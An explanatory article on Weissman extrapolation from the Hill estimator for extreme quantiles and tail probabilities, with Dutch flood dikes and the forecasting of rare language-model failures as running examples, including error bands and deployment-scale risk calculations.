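# Weissman extrapolation: estimating extreme quantiles and tail probabilities from the Hill estimator

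## Heavy tails, high quantiles and the Hill estimator

Weissman extrapolation is a method for estimating the size or frequency of values rarer than any in the data. Ishay Weissman published it in 1978. It belongs to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest observations in a sample. An analyst first measures how quickly the largest observations thin out, usually with Bruce Hill's 1975 estimator, and then assumes that values beyond the data thin out at the same rate.

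Suppose a developer runs 5,000 test prompts through a language model and gives each answer a positive score that rises as the answer comes closer to a specified failure. An answer counts as a failure if its score passes a fixed high level, and none of the 5,000 does. The developer is worried about a failure that happens once in a billion queries. At that rate, the chance of seeing even one in 5,000 prompts is about 1 in 200,000, so the developer would almost certainly see no failures whether the true rate was one in a billion, one in ten billion or zero.

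Rates this low matter because deployed models handle so many queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed models' traffic at billions a day. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user sent one query, we would expect about one failure of a kind that occurs once in a billion queries.

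### The Dutch sea dikes

Flood engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm surge broke the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands and killed 1,836 people there. The water at Hoek van Holland, near Rotterdam, reached 3.85 metres above the national reference level. According to *Risk Revealed*, by Embrechts, Hofert and Chavez-Demoulin, the height of a dike until the middle of the century was the highest recorded water level plus about half a metre.

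After the flood the Dutch government replaced that rule with a probability. *On the Estimation of the Extreme-Value Index and Large Quantile Estimation* (Dekkers and de Haan, 1989) gives the requirement as a 1 in 10,000 chance that the sea rises above the dikes at any time in a given year. This figure applied to the west of the country, where a flood would do the most damage, and other regions had laxer ones. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (Expertise Network for Flood Protection, 2017) puts the available tide records at perhaps a hundred years, so the dike height has to be extrapolated far beyond the data.

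Since January 2017, Dutch flood protection standards have limited the probability of flooding instead of specifying a water level, as the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision* describes. The probability of flooding depends on the strength of a dike as well as the height of the water, so engineers still need the probability of extreme water levels to calculate it.

### Quantiles, and where the data stop

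Some vocabulary is needed to state the problem exactly. Let X be one random observation: a prompt's score, or the height of a storm tide. Its *survival function* is the probability that X exceeds a given level x:

S(x) = P(X > x)

The *quantile* at tail probability p is the level that a new observation exceeds with probability p. Dike builders need the quantile for a given p, while the developer needs p for a fixed failure level. A quantile is *extreme* when p is about 1/n or smaller, where n is the sample size.

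The *order statistics* X(1), X(2), ..., X(n) are the sample sorted from largest to smallest.

The obvious estimate of S(x) is the share of the sample above x. With 5,000 scores, this estimate is a step function that falls in multiples of 1/5,000 and reaches zero at the largest score, X(1). It gives good quantile estimates for p = 1/100, where about fifty observations lie above the quantile. For any p below 1/5,000 it returns X(1), so the estimated level is the same for a 1-in-10,000 event and a 1-in-a-billion event. The old dike rule, which added half a metre to the highest observed level, had the same defect.

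Dekkers and de Haan write that when p is below 1/n, "nothing can be done without imposing extra conditions on F", where F is the unknown distribution. What follows depends on which condition the analyst imposes.

### Pareto tails and regular variation

Weissman extrapolation, in the form that uses Hill's estimator, imposes a *Pareto tail*. Above some threshold u, the survival function is a constant times a power of x:

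S(x) = C · x^(−α) for x ≥ u

The exponent α is the *tail index*. If α = 2, doubling the level cuts the probability of exceeding it by a factor of four, and it does so at every point of the tail. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more probability left at great distances. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log S(x) = log C − α · log x

which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Aban and Meerschaert (2004), in *Generalized least-squares estimators for the thickness of heavy tails*, start from the same fact: on log-log axes, the upper end of a power-law sample resembles a straight line. Extrapolation amounts to extending that line with a ruler.

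It is often easier to work with γ = 1/α, here called the *slope*, because the quantiles grow like (1/p)^γ. Making an event a hundred times rarer multiplies its level by ten if γ = 0.5 and by a hundred if γ = 1. For an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, it instead adds a fixed amount to the level, about 4.6 times the distribution's mean, however far out one starts.

Real distributions are seldom exactly Pareto anywhere, so the theory asks for less. A survival function is *regularly varying* if, far enough out, multiplying the level by a factor t multiplies the probability of exceeding it by about t^(−α), and the approximation becomes exact in the limit:

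S(tx) / S(x) → t^(−α) as x → ∞, for every t > 0

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives an equivalent form, S(x) = L(x) · x^(−α), in which L is "slowly varying", meaning that L(tx)/L(x) tends to 1 as x grows. A constant L gives the exact Pareto tail. The logarithm is also slowly varying. Doubling x raises log x by 10% when x is a thousand and by 5% when x is a million, so a tail of the form log(x) · x^(−α) straightens only slowly on log-log axes. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) notes that if the survival function varies regularly with index −α, the high quantiles vary regularly with index γ.

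Regular variation is a limiting property, so it doesn't specify the level above which the line is straight enough to use. That level can differ greatly between two distributions with the same α.

### The Hill estimator

Hill (1975) proposed estimating the tail without assuming anything about the shape of the rest of the distribution. Take the k largest observations and use the next one down, X(k+1), as the threshold u. The Hill estimate of γ is the average log-ratio of the k observations to the threshold:

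estimated γ = (1/k) · [ log(X(1)/u) + log(X(2)/u) + … + log(X(k)/u) ]

The Hill estimator uses logarithms because they turn a Pareto tail into an exponential one. If the tail above u is exactly Pareto, then among observations that exceed u, the probability that log(X/u) exceeds y is S(u·e^y)/S(u) = e^(−αy). The log-ratios therefore have an exponential distribution with mean 1/α = γ, so their average estimates γ.

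Maximum likelihood leads to the same place, as the lecture notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* show. For a Pareto tail the log-likelihood of the k exceedances is, up to terms without α, k·log α minus α times the sum of the log-ratios. Setting its derivative to zero makes 1/α equal to their average. (The notes report the reciprocal, an estimate of α. Both conventions are common, and it is worth checking which one a given author uses.)

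To illustrate the Hill estimator, suppose the six largest scores in a sample are 60, 24, 20, 13, 12 and 10. With k = 5, the threshold is 10, and the ratios of the other scores to it are 6, 2.4, 2, 1.3 and 1.2. Their natural logarithms are 1.79, 0.88, 0.69, 0.26 and 0.18. The unrounded logarithms add up to 3.81, and nearly half of that comes from the largest score. Dividing the sum by 5 gives an estimated γ of 0.76, or an α of about 1.3.

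The standard error of the Hill estimator, the typical size of its random error, is about γ/√k. Belzile and Davison (2026) give the large-sample result behind this formula in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*. For the six scores, which give five exceedances, the standard error is 0.76/√5, or 0.34. The range within one standard error of the estimate runs from γ = 0.42 to γ = 1.10, which includes both distributions with a finite variance and distributions with no finite mean.

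In the example with 5,000 prompts, the developer uses the top 100 scores, so k = 100 and the standard error is a tenth of γ. An estimate of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.05. Even an error this small can matter, because the Weissman formula raises a very large number to the power of the estimated γ.

### How many observations to use

The analyst has to choose k, and the two ways of getting it wrong pull in opposite directions. If k is small, a handful of scores decides the answer. Here is the Hill estimate from the same six scores at every possible k:

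| k | Threshold u | Estimated γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.76 |

The estimate jumps up and down as each new observation is added. *Robust and Smooth Estimation of the Extreme Tail Index* (2025) describes this zigzag as typical of Hill's estimator and counts it among the estimator's main drawbacks. A larger k reduces it, but halving the standard error takes four times as many exceedances. Belzile and Davison suggest using at least 20 or so exceedances, whatever the sample size, though at 20 the standard error is still 22% of γ.

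Raising k lowers the threshold, and if k is large enough, the threshold falls below the tail. With k = 4,000 in the example, most of the scores in the average would come from ordinary prompts, whose spread may be unrelated to that of the dangerous ones. The average would then be precise but wrong, and the formula γ/√k does not include this error, which is called bias.

The theory reconciles the two demands by letting the sample grow, with k going to infinity while k/n goes to zero. Belzile and Davison therefore conclude that a fixed percentage of the data is not an appropriate rule, but people still use one. *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (2026), which applies Hill's estimator and then Weissman extrapolation to financial losses, takes the top 7% of its tail sample and calls that a conventional fraction. Belzile and Davison's objection has less force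 than it may seem for someone with a single sample, because a condition on how k behaves as n grows does not determine whether 100 or 350 is the better choice out of 5,000. That choice depends on where the particular tail becomes close to a power law.

### What the method assumes

The observations must be independent draws. High tides are not independent, since one storm can produce several in a row. When Dekkers and de Haan analysed the record from the island of Terschelling, they therefore kept only winter high tides that passed a threshold and were far enough apart in time, which left 588 observations from 1932 to 1985. Prompt scores are also dependent when many of the prompts are rewordings of one another. If the top 100 scores came from ten prompts in ten near-identical versions each, the standard error would be closer to γ/√10 (32% of γ) than to the formula's γ/√100 (10% of γ).

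The sample and the deployment data must also come from the same distribution. Dekkers and de Haan discarded every Terschelling reading from before 1932 because the closure of the Zuider Zee that year had changed the waters around the island. Jones and colleagues make the assumption explicitly for language models, and note that beta-test data can partly correct a mismatch between test queries and real ones, but not changes in the queries over time. No tail formula can correct for a difference in distribution, because even a slope that fits the test prompts perfectly describes only those prompts.

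Scores must be positive, at least above the threshold, because the estimator takes their logarithms. They also need a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to every score changes the Hill estimate, while multiplying every score by ten does not. Adding 10 to each of the six invented scores lowers the estimate from 0.76 to 0.48. This shift does not change the true γ, because the constant becomes negligible relative to scores far enough into the tail, but it still affects the estimate from a finite sample.

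Finally, the score must be unbounded, with a heavy tail. A probability doesn't qualify because it cannot exceed 1, and water levels may not qualify either. Dekkers and de Haan applied Pickands' estimator, which allows γ to take either sign, to the Terschelling data. Most of their estimates were negative, including the one of about −0.17 that they used to calculate the quantile. A negative γ means that the distribution has a finite upper limit, so the dike problem is a poor example of a Pareto tail, although it does require estimating far beyond the data.

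Hill's estimator could not have revealed this, because it averages logarithms of ratios greater than one and so returns a positive number for any sample, including one from a distribution with a ceiling. Belzile and Davison compare it with maximum likelihood for the generalized Pareto distribution, a more flexible model that also allows γ to be zero or negative. The standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is about (1 + γ)/√k, which at γ = 0.5 is three times Hill's. Hill's estimator is more precise because it assumes a heavy tail, and the analyst needs grounds for that assumption other than the Hill estimate itself.

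## From a fitted slope to a far quantile or a failure probability

The slope describes how fast the tail falls but not where it starts, so estimating a quantile or a probability also requires one point on the tail. The Weissman estimator uses the threshold u, because we can count how many observations in the sample exceed it.

### The ratio of two quantiles

Take two small probabilities, t and p, with p much the smaller. Let x_t be the level that a new observation exceeds with probability t, and x_p the level that it exceeds with probability p. If both levels lie in an exact Pareto tail, then

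t = C · x_t^(−α) and p = C · x_p^(−α)

Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates the unknown constant C and leaves t/p = (x_p/x_t)^α. Raising both sides to the power γ = 1/α gives

x_p = x_t · (t/p)^γ

An analyst who knows one high quantile and the slope can therefore calculate every higher quantile.

Danielsson and de Vries (1997), in *Beyond the Sample*, derive the estimator this way for uses such as banks' value-at-risk calculations. They start from a tail that is only approximately Pareto, so their equation has an extra factor that depends on how far the tail departs from a power law at each of the two levels. They drop that factor to get the estimator.

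Bobbia, Dombry and Varron (2019), in *The coupling method in extreme value theory*, start from regular variation, under which x_p/x_t tends to (t/p)^γ as both levels move outwards with t/p fixed. In practice t/p can be in the millions, and a limit for fixed ratios gives little information about ratios that large. When Bobbia and colleagues let the ratio grow with the sample size, they add a condition on how quickly the tail approaches a power law (ρ < 0 in second-order theory). The tail log(x) · x^(−α), which straightens slowly on log-log axes, fails that condition.

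To apply the formula, the analyst sets t = k/n. Since k of the n observations lie above u, the threshold is a natural estimate of x_t, and the Hill estimate takes the place of γ. The result is the Weissman estimator:

estimated x_p = u · (k/(np))^γ = u · d^γ

*Dealing with seasonal variability and inter-site dependence in regional flood frequency analysis* (2017) points out that the two factors rest on different evidence. The threshold u is a non-parametric estimate of a moderately high quantile, so it requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. The second factor extrapolates beyond u and does require such an assumption. According to *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026), the extrapolation is exact if the tail is Pareto and the analyst knows both γ and the probability of exceeding u.

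### The example in numbers

Suppose that the 101st largest of the developer's 5,000 scores is 10, and that the Hill estimate from the 100 scores above it is 0.5. Then u = 10, k/n = 0.02 and α = 2. For an event of one in a billion, the extrapolation ratio is

d = 0.02 / 10^(−9) = 2 × 10^7

and the estimated level is 10 × (2 × 10^7)^0.5, or about 44,700. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

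| Tail probability p | Extrapolation ratio d | Estimated level | Expected number of scores above it in 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 20,000 | 1,414 | 0.005 |
| 1 in a billion | 20 million | 44,721 | 0.000005 |

The highest score in the sample is probably around 100. The developer has therefore observed the tail over about a hundredfold drop in probability, and is assuming that the slope stays the same over a further 200,000-fold drop.

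### Three forms of the estimator

The formula above gives the level for a chosen p. The developer instead needs p for a fixed failure level x. Setting x = u · (k/(np))^γ, dividing by u and raising both sides to the power 1/γ gives (x/u)^(1/γ) = k/(np), and therefore

estimated p = (k/n) · (x/u)^(−1/γ)

The first factor is the share of the sample above the threshold. The second is the estimated chance that a score above the threshold also exceeds x.

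The quantile and probability forms are inverses of each other. Substituting the estimated quantile u · d^γ for x makes the ratio x/u equal to d^γ. Raising this ratio to the power −1/γ gives 1/d = np/k, and multiplying by k/n returns p. In the example, a failure level of 44,721 gives back one in a billion. If failures instead began at a score of 20,000, the estimated probability would be 0.02 × 2,000^(−2), or five in a billion. Both formulas describe the same straight line on log-log axes, which passes through (u, k/n) with slope −1/γ. Danielsson and de Vries remark that it does not matter from which axis one looks at it.

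The third form is the *return period*, which is 1/p:

estimated return period = (n/k) · (x/u)^(1/γ)

The return period of x is the average number of observations up to and including the first one above x, if the observations are independent. Engineers often prefer it because "once in 10,000 years" is easier to picture than an annual probability of 0.0001, but readers can easily mistake it for a schedule. If the return period is a billion queries, there is an even chance that the first failure comes within about 693 million queries, and a 37% chance that a billion queries pass without one.

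### Weissman's derivation

Weissman derived the formula differently. The established method at the time was to split the data into blocks, such as years, and keep only the largest value in each. Tiago de Oliveira (2017), in *Statistical Analysis With Partial Information*, traces that method's full development to a 1958 book by E. J. Gumbel. Weissman instead took the k largest observations from the whole sample and used the joint distribution they approach as the sample grows.

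He worked this out most fully for the Gumbel case, which covers lighter tails such as the exponential and the normal. There, the gaps between successive top observations behave like independent exponential variables. The gap between the largest and second-largest observations has mean δ, the next has mean δ/2, the one after that δ/3, and so on. The single parameter δ therefore determines the mean of every gap.

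Maximum likelihood estimates δ by the average of the k largest observations minus the kth largest. The estimated quantile is then

kth largest observation + δ · log(k/(np))

Logarithms carry this result over to heavy tails, because they turn a Pareto tail into an exponential one, here with δ = γ. Applying the formula to the logarithms of the data gives

log(estimated x_p) = log X(k) + γ · log(k/(np))

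and taking exponentials turns the sum into the product X(k) · (k/(np))^γ. The average that estimated δ has become an average of log-ratios, which is Hill's estimator except for one detail.

Weissman uses the kth largest observation as the threshold, while Hill uses the (k+1)th, so one of Weissman's k log-ratios is always log 1 = 0. For the six invented scores used earlier (60, 24, 20, 13, 12 and 10), Weissman's maximum likelihood estimate from the top five is 0.58, while Hill's estimate with k = 5 is 0.76. Weissman also gave a minimum-variance version that divides by k − 1 instead of k. This gives 0.72, exactly the Hill estimate with k = 4. The choice of divisor matters for five observations, but for a hundred it changes the slope by only 1%.

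Tiago de Oliveira reports that when every observation follows a Gumbel distribution, the maxima of k equal blocks generally give more precise estimates than the k largest observations do. Block maxima also work better for dependent data such as tides, because a storm usually supplies only one annual maximum.

But that comparison assumes the model describes the whole distribution, and the developer has no reason to believe this about prompt scores. If she randomly divided the 5,000 prompts into 100 blocks of 50, about 36 blocks would contain none of the top 100 scores. The maxima of those blocks would lie at or below the threshold, where the scores may not follow a power law.

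### Hill's likelihood gives the same answer

The lecture notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* also reach Weissman's formula from the likelihood in Hill's *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution* (1975). Suppose that S(x) = C · x^(−α) holds exactly above a known threshold u, and that the distribution below u could be anything. An observation below the threshold then contributes only the fact that it is below, which statisticians call censoring. The likelihood is

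[product over the k exceedances of α · C · X(i)^(−α−1)] · (1 − C · u^(−α))^(n−k)

This looks as though it ties C and α together, but they separate if we write s for C · u^(−α), the probability of exceeding u. The likelihood becomes

s^k · (1 − s)^(n−k) × [product over the k exceedances of (α/X(i)) · (X(i)/u)^(−α)]

The part before the multiplication sign is the likelihood of k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability s. It is largest at s = k/n. The part in brackets contains only α and is largest when 1/α equals the Hill estimate. Putting both values back into S(x) gives

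estimated S(x) = (k/n) · (x/u)^(−1/γ)

which is the tail-probability form of the Weissman estimator. The number of exceedances fixes the height of the line at u, and their sizes fix its slope.

The notes write Weissman's likelihood much like Hill's, with a constant c in place of C. In Weissman's version, c · x^(−α) is the expected number of observations above x in the whole sample, while in Hill's, C · x^(−α) is the probability that a single observation exceeds x, so c = nC. Because the methods are so similar, the notes call the slope estimate the Hill-Weissman estimator.

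### Other estimates of the share above the threshold

Published formulas and software differ in how they estimate the probability of exceeding u. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (Belzile, Dutang and colleagues, 2022) gives the Weissman estimator with (k+1)/(n+1) in place of k/n. In the running example, this raises the share from 0.02 to 0.0202 and the one-in-a-billion level from 44,721 to about 44,940, or about 0.5%. The estimated probability of exceeding a fixed level rises by about 1%. With k = 5 and n = 5,000, that probability would rise by 20%, so when comparing programs on a small number of exceedances, it helps to check which version each one uses. Belzile and colleagues also note that ReIns, a package for the statistical language R, accepts either a probability or a return period.

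A much larger discrepancy can come from the choice of n. *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* fits its tail to positive losses only, and counts only those observations when it calculates the share above the threshold. This is legitimate, but the resulting probability applies only to observations with a loss, and has to be multiplied by the proportion of losses to apply to all observations. Similarly, if 4,000 of 5,000 answers to prompts scored zero and the developer discarded them before fitting, k/n would be 100/1,000 instead of 100/5,000. The slope and the threshold would be unchanged, but every estimated failure probability would be five times too high for ordinary traffic.

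Even with the right n, k/n understates how often the true values exceed u when some values are known only to be at least a certain size, as with insurance claims that are still open. *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* replaces k/n with an estimate of the survival probability that allows for these values, and it also modifies the slope estimator.

The share above the threshold can also vary between groups that have the same slope. *Extreme quantile regression in a proportional tail framework* (2020) estimates one γ for all the data and a circumstance-dependent multiplier for the tail probability. Suppose coding prompts were twice as likely as the average prompt to exceed any high score. Their share above u would be 0.04, and their one-in-a-billion level would be 10 × (4 × 10^7)^0.5, or about 63,200.

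### From one query to a whole deployment

The estimated p applies to one new query. In the running example, each prompt received one scored answer, so p averages over both the prompts and the randomness in the model's answers. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what p implies for N queries.

The expected number of failures in N queries is Np, where p is the probability that a single query fails. If p = 10^(−9), ten billion queries would produce ten failures on average, and a widely used model could receive that many queries within days.

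The probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

if the queries are independent. For small p this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), which is also safer to compute. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − p to exactly 1 once p falls below about 10^(−16), and the first formula then returns a risk of zero for any number of queries. At one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% in 100 million queries, 63% in a billion and 95% in three billion. In ten billion queries it is 99.995%.

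The expected number of failures in N queries, each failing with probability p, is Np. This approximates the probability of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^N, only when Np is well below 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day and fails on each with probability one in a million. The paper correctly gives an average of one harmful output a day, but it also gives 1 as the approximate value of 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is actually about 0.63. The model would have no failures on about 37% of days, exactly one on another 37%, and two or more on the remaining 26%.

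Which number matters depends on the harm. If each failure does a limited amount of damage, the developer can multiply the damage by Np. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the probability of at least one is more relevant. Jones and colleagues call this probability the aggregate risk, and they allow each query i to have its own failure probability p_i:

1 − (1 − p_1) · (1 − p_2) · … · (1 − p_N)

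When all the probabilities are equal, this reduces to the earlier formula.

Dependence between queries changes the probability of at least one failure but not the expected number of failures. Suppose failures always came in bursts of ten, because anyone who found a prompt that caused a failure sent nine more like it. Ten billion queries would still produce ten failures on average, but in an average of one burst. The chance of seeing any failure would fall from 99.995% to about 63%.

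A developer can also start from a tolerable risk and calculate the required level. To keep the chance of any failure in ten billion independent queries at 1%, p must be about 10^(−12). The extrapolation ratio is then 2 × 10^10, and the Weissman estimate of the corresponding level is about 1.41 million. According to the fitted line, the model would meet this target only if the failure threshold were at least that high, far above the sample's highest score, which was probably around 100.

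## How an error in the tail index grows with the extrapolation ratio

The developer estimated the one-in-a-billion level from 100 scores, and a different set of 5,000 prompts would have produced a different 100. If the Hill estimate had been one standard error higher, at 0.55 instead of 0.50, the estimated level would have been about 104,000 instead of 44,721.

### Three sources of error

Let a hat mark an estimate, and let x_t be the true level that a new observation exceeds with probability k/n. The threshold u is an estimate of x_t. Taking logarithms of the Weissman formula and subtracting the logarithm of the true quantile gives

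log(x̂_p / x_p) = log(u / x_t) + (γ̂ − γ) · log d + [γ · log d − log(x_p / x_t)]

The first term is the error in the threshold, and the second is log d times the error in the slope. The bracket measures how far the tail departs from a power law between x_t and x_p. This section assumes an exact Pareto tail, for which the bracket is zero. The next section covers the bias when the tail is only approximately Pareto.

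The threshold error stays the same size however far out the target lies, while log d multiplies the slope error. Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021), in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, write out the logarithm of the Weissman estimate similarly and note that the log d term dominates as d grows.

### The standard deviations

The threshold error arises because the number of scores above a fixed level varies from sample to sample. In a sample of 5,000, we expect 100 scores above the true 2% level, with a standard deviation of about √100 = 10. The true probability of exceeding u therefore differs from k/n by a relative error of about 1/√k, or 10% here. Since quantiles grow like (1/p)^γ, the error in log u has a standard deviation of about γ/√k.

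The slope error has the same standard deviation, because the Hill estimate also has standard error γ/√k. Multiplying this by log d gives γ · log d/√k.

These two errors are independent under an exact Pareto tail. The ratios of the top scores to u have the same distribution wherever u happens to fall, so an unusually high threshold carries no information about whether the slope estimate is too high. We can therefore add the variances:

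standard deviation of log x̂_p ≈ γ · √((1 + log²d)/k)

The 1 under the square root comes from the threshold and the log²d from the slope.

For the probability of exceeding a fixed level x, the same subtraction gives

log(p̂/p) = log((k/n)/S(u)) + (1/γ − 1/γ̂) · log(x/u)

When the error in γ is small, 1/γ − 1/γ̂ is about (γ̂ − γ)/γ². The distance log(x/u) is about γ · log d, so the second term is about ((γ̂ − γ)/γ) · log d. Its standard deviation is log d/√k, and the first term's is 1/√k. Together they give

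standard deviation of log p̂ ≈ √((1 + log²d)/k)

The precision of the probability estimate does not depend on the slope γ. With a lighter tail, the Hill estimate has a smaller absolute error, but a given proportional shift in the level changes the probability by more, and the two effects cancel. An analyst can therefore calculate the precision from k, n and the target probability alone, before collecting any data.

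*Second-Order Refined Peaks-Over-Threshold Modelling for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Beirlant, Joossens and Segers, 2009) proves a large-sample version of this result, in which d approaches a fixed number as the sample grows. The variance is (1 + log²d)/k. The paper also proves that the errors in the threshold and the slope become independent even when the tail is only approximately Pareto.

### One in a billion from 100 scores

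In the running example, d is 2 × 10^7 and log d is 16.8. With k = 100, the standard deviation of log p̂ is √(1 + 16.8²)/10, or 1.68. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is 3.3 on the log scale. Since e^3.3 is about 27, the developer's estimate of one in a billion could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

For ten billion queries, the developer's forecast is 10 failures, with a band from about 0.4 to 270. The uncertainty matters even more for a smaller deployment of 100 million queries, where the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% at the estimated rate, 0.4% at the low end of the band and 93% at the high end.

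Much less goes wrong close to the data. For an event of one in 500, d is 10 and the band is a factor of about 1.6 each way. Here is how it widens with k = 100, n = 5,000 and γ = 0.5:

| Tail probability p | Extrapolation ratio d | 95% factor for the probability | 95% factor for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 in a million | 20,000 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
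| 1 in a billion | 20 million | 27 | 5.2 |
| 1 in a trillion | 20 billion | 105 | 10 |

Far from the data, each further tenfold drop in p widens the band for the probability by a factor of about 1.6. Going from one in a million to one in a billion therefore makes the event a thousand times rarer but the band only about four times wider. This relatively slow growth is why extrapolation over such distances is possible, provided the tail is Pareto.

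Threshold error contributes little to these bands. It accounts for 16% of the variance of log p̂ at d = 10 and less than half a percent at d = 2 × 10^7. *Confidence regions for high quantiles of a heavy tailed distribution* (Peng and Qi, 2006) gives a simple interval that ignores this error, and a formula for the resulting loss of coverage. For a 95% interval, the loss is about two percentage points at d = 10 and 0.04 points at d = 2 × 10^7.

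The same applies to errors in the fraction of a particular group that exceeds the threshold, which *Extreme quantile regression in a proportional tail framework* estimates separately from the slope. If the developer overestimated by 30% how often coding prompts exceed u, their estimated failure probability would also be 30% too high, a small error compared with a factor of 27.

Insurers often extrapolate over shorter distances. Beirlant and colleagues analyse 371 car insurance claims of at least €1.2 million and estimate that about 0.75% of such claims exceed €7 million. A Weissman estimate from the 95 largest claims would have an extrapolation ratio of about 34 and a 95% band extending a factor of about 2.1 each way. Its relative standard error would be about 38%. Three of the claims did exceed €7 million, so the proportion could also be estimated by counting, but a count of three has a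 relative standard error of about 58%. At this distance, the Pareto assumption makes the estimate more precise but isn't needed to obtain one. The developer has no failures to count, so can't make the same comparison.

### How many prompts a narrower band needs

If the developer wants the band to extend a factor of 3 each way, 1.96 · √(1 + log²d)/√k must equal log 3, or about 1.1. With d = 2 × 10^7, k must be about 900. If the threshold stays at the top 2% of scores, getting 900 exceedances takes about 45,000 prompts, nine times as many as before. Narrowing the band to a factor of 2 would take about 113,000 prompts.

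These test sets are large but not impossible. Estimating a one-in-a-billion rate to within a factor of 3 by counting failures would take roughly three billion queries.

An option that needs no more prompts is to keep the 5,000 and lower the threshold until 900 scores lie above it. The lower threshold is further from the target, so d rises to 1.8 × 10^8, and the band becomes a factor of about 3.5. But the calculation now assumes a Pareto tail across the top 18% of scores instead of the top 2%, which is a much stronger assumption.

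The extra prompts must also be independent. If near-identical rewordings cut the effective k from 100 to 10, the band for a one-in-a-billion event would extend by a factor of roughly 34,000 in each direction. Rewording existing prompts to reach 45,000 would therefore do little to narrow the band.

Daouia and colleagues study data split between several machines that can exchange only summaries. If all the data come from the same distribution, suitably weighted averages of the machines' slope estimates, and of the logarithms of their quantile estimates, are as precise in large samples as estimates from the combined data. Nine teams with 5,000 prompts each could therefore approach the precision of 45,000 prompts without sharing their prompts, as long as they all sampled from the same distribution and scored the answers in the same way.

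### Overestimating α is the more dangerous error

According to *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026), if the estimate of α is (1 + θ) times the true value, the estimated probability of exceeding x is too small by a factor of x^(θα). When x is measured in multiples of the threshold, this factor equals d^θ.

In the running example, the true α is 2 and the failure level is 44,721, so the true probability is 10^(−9). If the developer's estimate of α is 20% too high, at 2.4, the estimated probability is about 3.5 × 10^(−11). If it is 20% too low, at 1.6, the estimated probability is about 2.9 × 10^(−8). Both probabilities are wrong by a factor of about 29. For ten billion queries, the developer would forecast about 0.35 failures with α at 2.4 and about 290 with α at 1.6, when the correct forecast is 10.

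Although the two errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale, Gösgens and colleagues argue that they are not equally harmful. An engineer who overestimates α builds a dike that is too low, and one who underestimates it builds a dike that is higher than necessary. The argument also applies to a developer worried about a catastrophic failure, but it is weaker for milder failures. Overestimating the risk 29-fold could needlessly delay a useful model, and the delay may do more harm than a few extra minor failures.

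The Hill estimator is more likely to greatly overestimate α, which makes extreme events look rarer than they are, than to greatly underestimate it. In the Pareto model, k · γ̂/γ has a gamma distribution, so we can calculate the probability of each error exactly. With k = 100, the estimate of α is more than 20% too high in about 4% of samples and more than 20% too low in about 1%.

The band of a factor of 27 each way does not show this asymmetry because it is based on a normal distribution for the error in log p̂. If we use the gamma distribution instead and ignore the small threshold error, the middle 95% of estimates for an event with a true probability of one in a billion runs from 47 times too low to 18 times too high.

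More exceedances reduce the danger quickly. Gösgens and colleagues show that the probability of overestimating α by more than a factor of 1/(1 − θ) falls roughly like e^(−k·f(θ)), where

f(θ) = −θ − log(1 − θ)

An overestimate of 20% corresponds to θ = 1/6, for which f is about 0.0157. In the exact Pareto model, e^(−k·f(θ)) is also an upper bound on the probability of an overestimate at least this large. At k = 100 the bound is 21%, well above the true probability of 4%. At k = 900 it is less than one in a million. The developer could also deliberately lower the estimate of α, which is one of the cautious methods in the section on confidence intervals.

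### How far the theory allows

Smith and Weissman (1987) gave one of the first warnings about this kind of error, nine years after Weissman published the estimator. In *Large deviations of tail estimators based on the Pareto approximation*, they examined the relative error of a tail probability calculated from a Hill estimate of α. They found general conditions under which this error goes to zero as the threshold and the distance beyond it grow together. They presented the results as a "warning against the automatic extrapolation of estimates based on extreme-value approximations".

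The error they studied includes both the error in α and the departure from a power law. *On the estimation of extreme tail probabilities* (Hall and Weissman, 1997) later proposed using a version of the bootstrap, which resamples the observations, to judge from the data how accurate the Pareto approximation is.

For the Weissman quantile estimator, the limit on extrapolation has a simple form. Suppose that k goes to infinity while k/n goes to zero, that d goes to infinity, that ρ is negative, and that k grows slowly enough for bias to be negligible. Then

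(√k / log d) · log(x̂_p / x_p) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance γ²

This agrees with the standard deviation derived earlier, since the threshold's share of the error disappears as d grows. But the theorem does not by itself guarantee that the estimate approaches the true value. The error in log x̂_p is of the order of log d/√k, so it vanishes only if

log d / √k → 0

Bobbia and colleagues state that the estimator is consistent (x̂_p/x_p tends to 1) if and only if this condition holds. They write the condition with log(np) instead of log d, which is equivalent because the two differ only by log k, and log k becomes negligible relative to √k.

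The condition is easy to meet as the sample grows. If the developer keeps enlarging the test set and the target probability falls as fast as 1/n², log d grows only in proportion to log n, so it is enough for k to grow like any positive power of n, such as √n.

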